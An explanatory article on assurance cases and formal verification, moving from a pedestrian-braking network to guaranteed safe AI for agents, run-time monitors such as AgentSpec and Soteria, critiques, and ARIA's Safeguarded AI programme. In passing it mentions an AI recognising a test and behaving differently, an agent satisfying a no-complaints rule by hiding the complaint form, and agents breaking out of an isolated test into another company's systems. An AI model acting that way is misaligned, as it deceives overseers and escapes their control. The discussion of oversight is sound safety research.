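5. Verification tests the network on images that played no part in training. The SMIRK team also reported results for subgroups, including children, because a good average can hide a poor result for one group.
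6. Deployment integrates the network and monitors it in use. SMIRK includes a second network that flags images unlike the training data.

If the monitor in stage 6 rejects an unusual image, SMIRK does not brake. This prevents false alarms but also leaves an unusual-looking pedestrian unprotected. The developers have to argue that this trade-off is right for a system whose driver is still watching the road.

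The resulting claim covers simple simulated roads and could not support approval of a production car. But the work provides a public example of a complete assurance case, which is rare because companies usually keep theirs confidential.

### A reachability proof inside the argument

The SMIRK case relied on testing, but a reachability proof could replace testing in one part of a similar argument. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a pedestrian standing 40 m ahead when the first image arrives. The camera takes ten images a second. As soon as the network recognises the pedestrian, the car brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 18.75 m to stop. The car is 19 m from the pedestrian when the fifteenth image arrives and 17.5 m away at the sixteenth, so it stops in time if the network recognises the pedestrian in any of the first 15 images.

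That conditional statement is what the proof contributes. The rest of the argument needs other evidence, and each claim has its own defeaters.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time if the network recognises the pedestrian in one of the first 15 images | Reachability proof | An error in the verification tool |
| The network does so in nearly every encounter | Tests with many independent encounters | A dark coat that it misses in all 15 images |
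| The test images represent the permitted roads | Data records and expert review | No images with low sun |
| The brakes reach 6 m/s² without delay | Track tests | Worn tyres |
| The car's computer runs the analysed network ten times a second | Comparison of outputs and timing tests | Lower numerical precision |
| The car operates only in the permitted conditions | Monitoring in service | A wet patch detected too late |
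| The car does not brake when the road is clear | Driving in normal traffic | Shadows that look like people |

The claims also depend on one another. If worn tyres reduce the braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 m to stop, and the network has only 12 images to recognise the pedestrian. The proof then has to be run again, and tests that counted recognition within 15 images as a success no longer support the recognition claim.

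Engineers can use the proof to decide what to count in the tests, which makes the tests more useful. As with perception contracts, the failure rate per image is a poor guide to the failure rate per encounter. A network that misses pedestrians in a random 7% of images almost never does so 15 times in a row, while one that never detects 1% of pedestrians fails in one encounter out of 100.

### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

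In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports her view. In 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case did not properly identify the fire hazard, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long.

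Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby respond to such failures in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They require developers to search for defeaters, record them and answer them, and to keep the answers in the case so that reviewers can judge them. A case is good enough when no remaining doubt could credibly change the decision. They also recommend asking how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For evidence $E$ and a claim $C$, one such measure is

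$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)} .$$

Suppose 100 independent simulated runs end without a crash. This result is about 169 times as likely if the car never crashes as if it crashes in 5% of runs, so it is good evidence against a 5% crash rate. But it is only 1.1 times as likely if the car never crashes as if it crashes in 0.1% of runs. A developer who wants to believe the car is safe could present the same 100 runs as proof against either crash rate. Writing down the rate being ruled out shows when the evidence against it is weak.

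The reply is partly convincing because it gives reviewers something to check, but a team under pressure can still list easy defeaters and answer them well. A search for defeaters by people with no stake in the result is probably a better safeguard than any notation, and *Assurance 2.0* does not guarantee such a search.

Verification tools can do some of that searching. Marabou searched the Boeing network for a violation, regardless of what the designers hoped, and found one. But a tool searches only within the model that engineers give it, so only a crash or a person who knows how LiDAR behaves near shiny walls could reveal a defeater such as the racing car's reflected laser beams.

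## What carries over to general AI agents

Closed-loop proofs usually cover machines with a few state variables and one well-defined task. Some researchers want comparable guarantees for AI in general, including agents. Agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, for example to search a database, send an email or make a payment.

### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

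Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue as follows:

1. AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear power plants, so they should meet standards at least as strict.
2. Testing alone cannot show that they do. Testers can miss failures, conditions change after release, and a system might recognise a test and behave differently.
3. A world model can describe mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
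4. A safety specification can state mathematically which effects are acceptable.
5. A verifier can prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculate an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

A developer with all three components could give a quantitative guarantee, such as a limit on how often serious accidents happen in a year.

Without a world model, a proof could establish only open-loop properties. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

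| Component | Cruise control | An agent that answers a company's email |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Six numbers and three equations | Messages, files, other programs and people |
| Safety specification | A minimum gap | "Do not harm customers or the company" |
| Verifier | A reachability tool | No tool that can analyse the whole loop |

### A world without a state vector

The state of the two cars is always six numbers, but an agent's state has no fixed size because it includes the conversation so far and every file, database and website the agent can change. Software is easier to model than people, because programs follow exact rules, whereas no equation predicts how a customer will react to an email.

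Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, as closed-loop proofs do for disturbances. This works for a pedestrian because their top speed limits where they can go, whatever they are thinking. But physical limits like this don't narrow down how a person might respond to an email. They could reply with anything, send money or forward it to a journalist.

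A model that allows every reaction is sound, and it is enough to prove some guarantees, such as that the agent never refunds more than the customer paid. Dalrymple and colleagues put guarantees that hold in every possible world at the top of their scale of world models. But a model that allows every reaction is not enough to prove that an email will not mislead its reader.

If the model is less cautious, the guarantee has to allow for its errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a specification proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least

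$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, an error probability of 0.1% per call gives only a 37% guarantee that every call is correct. Raising the guarantee to 99% requires an error probability of about one in 100,000 per call. Engineers can estimate an error probability that small for a brake on a test track, but it is hard to see how they could do so for an agent that deals with people, some of whom will try to trick it.

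The model can also be wrong about where the agent's environment ends. OpenAI's August 2026 incident report describes such a case, in which agents in a supposedly isolated test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Some object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. The system's knowledge might also be spread across billions of weights, where nobody could check it.

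### No agreed unsafe set

The cruise-control specification is one inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise, because people disagree about borderline cases and the effect of advice depends on facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding only advice that the system believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

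Developers could specify something measurable instead, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose. If the rule is that customers must not complain, an agent could comply by making the complaint form hard to find.

As with camera-based controllers, specifying the behaviour of the whole system avoids part of the problem. For example, a company can require a manager's approval for every payment above £1,000 without defining what it means to understand an invoice. This rule prevents only one of many kinds of harm.

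### Checking actions instead of the network

A language model with 10 billion weights has about 750,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Even an exact analysis of such a model would not solve the problems of modelling its environment and defining harm.

In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier can check each output before it takes effect, as a monitor checks a controller's actions against a control envelope. Nobody has to analyse the network itself, so its size does not matter. Agents have an advantage over aircraft because refusing a tool call is often a safe fallback.

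Blocking a forbidden action can leave a task half finished. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and then finds that company policy forbids the replacement booking. Blocking the booking obeys the policy but leaves the customer without a flight. The agent needed to check before cancelling that it could finish the task, just as a car's controller must check before accelerating that the car will still be able to stop.

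*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing run-time rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent tries to make a payment (the trigger) and the amount exceeds a limit (the condition), the system asks the user to confirm the payment (the response).

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, combine run-time rules with a proof about the agent's plan:

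1. A language model turns a company's written policy and tool descriptions into formal rules, and people check and correct them.
2. For each task, the agent writes a plan in the form of a flowchart of tool calls and conditions.
3. A program verifier called Dafny checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a check fails, the agent revises the plan, up to a fixed number of times.
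4. While the agent works, a monitor adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks it if the result would break a rule. The agent can then use the plan to find another way forward.

One airline rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not already flown part of it. Formally, every cancellation $c$ needs an earlier check $c'$ of the same reservation with a positive result:

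$$\forall c\ \exists c' : \quad c' \prec c, \quad \text{reservation}(c') = \text{reservation}(c), \quad \text{result}(c') = \text{true}.$$

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the four. The airline and retail tasks simulate customer service, and the Toolathlon tasks are longer jobs with files and documents.

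| Benchmark | Tasks | No guardrail, all completed | No guardrail, no rule broken | AgentSpec, no rule broken | Soteria, no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

With Soteria, none of the four models broke a rule in any task. The other methods kept to the rules in at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark. Soteria's perfect score is expected, though, because its monitor blocks the same violations that the evaluation counts. The proofs about plans were not enough on their own. With the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria kept 80% of airline tasks free of violations when it only verified the plans, and 100% when it also used the monitor.

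The completion rates are more informative. On the airline and retail tasks, Opus completed many more tasks with Soteria than without any guardrail, so a verified plan can help an agent as well as restrict it. On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria, but most of its completions without a guardrail involved a violation. The extra planning raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80.

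Plan verification can also enforce rules that require an action, such as the Toolathlon rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A blocking monitor can enforce a safety specification by stopping a forbidden call, but it cannot enforce a reach specification like this one because it cannot make the agent perform the required call.

The guarantee depends on the rules being correct and complete. Writing them took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas. He et al. corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the perfect score refers to the corrected set. A company that adopted the method would have to find such mistakes in its own rules. The rules also cover only tool calls, so they would not stop an agent from telling a customer something false.

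Soteria also needs a counterpart to the plant model. It assumes that each tool works as described, and it stops the task if a result contradicts the description. It would miss an error that does not show up in the result.

### The sceptics' case

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so any guarantee about the physical world is about a rough model of it. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof did not cover the physics of the landing or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk, according to an analysis Dickson cites. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

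Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. A claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Similarly, a proof can start from a set of states rather than one exact state, as the cruise-control proof does. This answers part of Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the world in enough detail to start a simulation. He points out that mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

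The reply works only if the model is also narrow enough to support a useful proof. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allows every possible human reaction would be sound, but no one could use it to prove that an AI system does not manipulate people.

Run-time monitoring is useful even when developers have a guarantee, because every guarantee has conditions and a monitor can check whether they still hold.

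Dickson also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely whether a new virus is dangerous. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

The objection applies to only the second of two proposals in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. The first is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It could work by comparing each order with a list. The second is a verifier that limits the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, which would need the biology that Dickson describes. Checking orders against a list is far more feasible, but it offers no protection against a dangerous virus that is not on the list.

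Dickson thinks the advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach requires only a limit on the probability of harm. The correction is fair, but calculating that limit still requires a model.

Dickson also objects that a customer with a valid proof about a machine still has to know that the proof describes the machine they are using. This objection is harder to answer because the customer has no direct way to check a chatbot on a distant server. Engineers face a similar problem when they convert a verified network to run on an aircraft's computer, but they have access to both versions.

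### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

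ARIA explained in November 2025 that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part because the programme's leaders thought they would probably not find a suitable one, and because they expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon (ARIA, 2025). Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs but would not make modelling and specification much easier until it was too late. ARIA's decision relies on a forecast of faster progress, so it does not show that he was wrong.

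The programme's new plan dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that £18 million meant for machine learning now goes to tools that help AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where formal methods already have a good record. In an earlier US programme, verified software components on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but says this cannot replace other work on AI safety.

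Later applications may include certifying whole physical systems, each with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. In May the tools were fully funded, but ARIA had not yet allocated all the money for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. The programme therefore also funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and show people cases where a specification permits something they did not intend.
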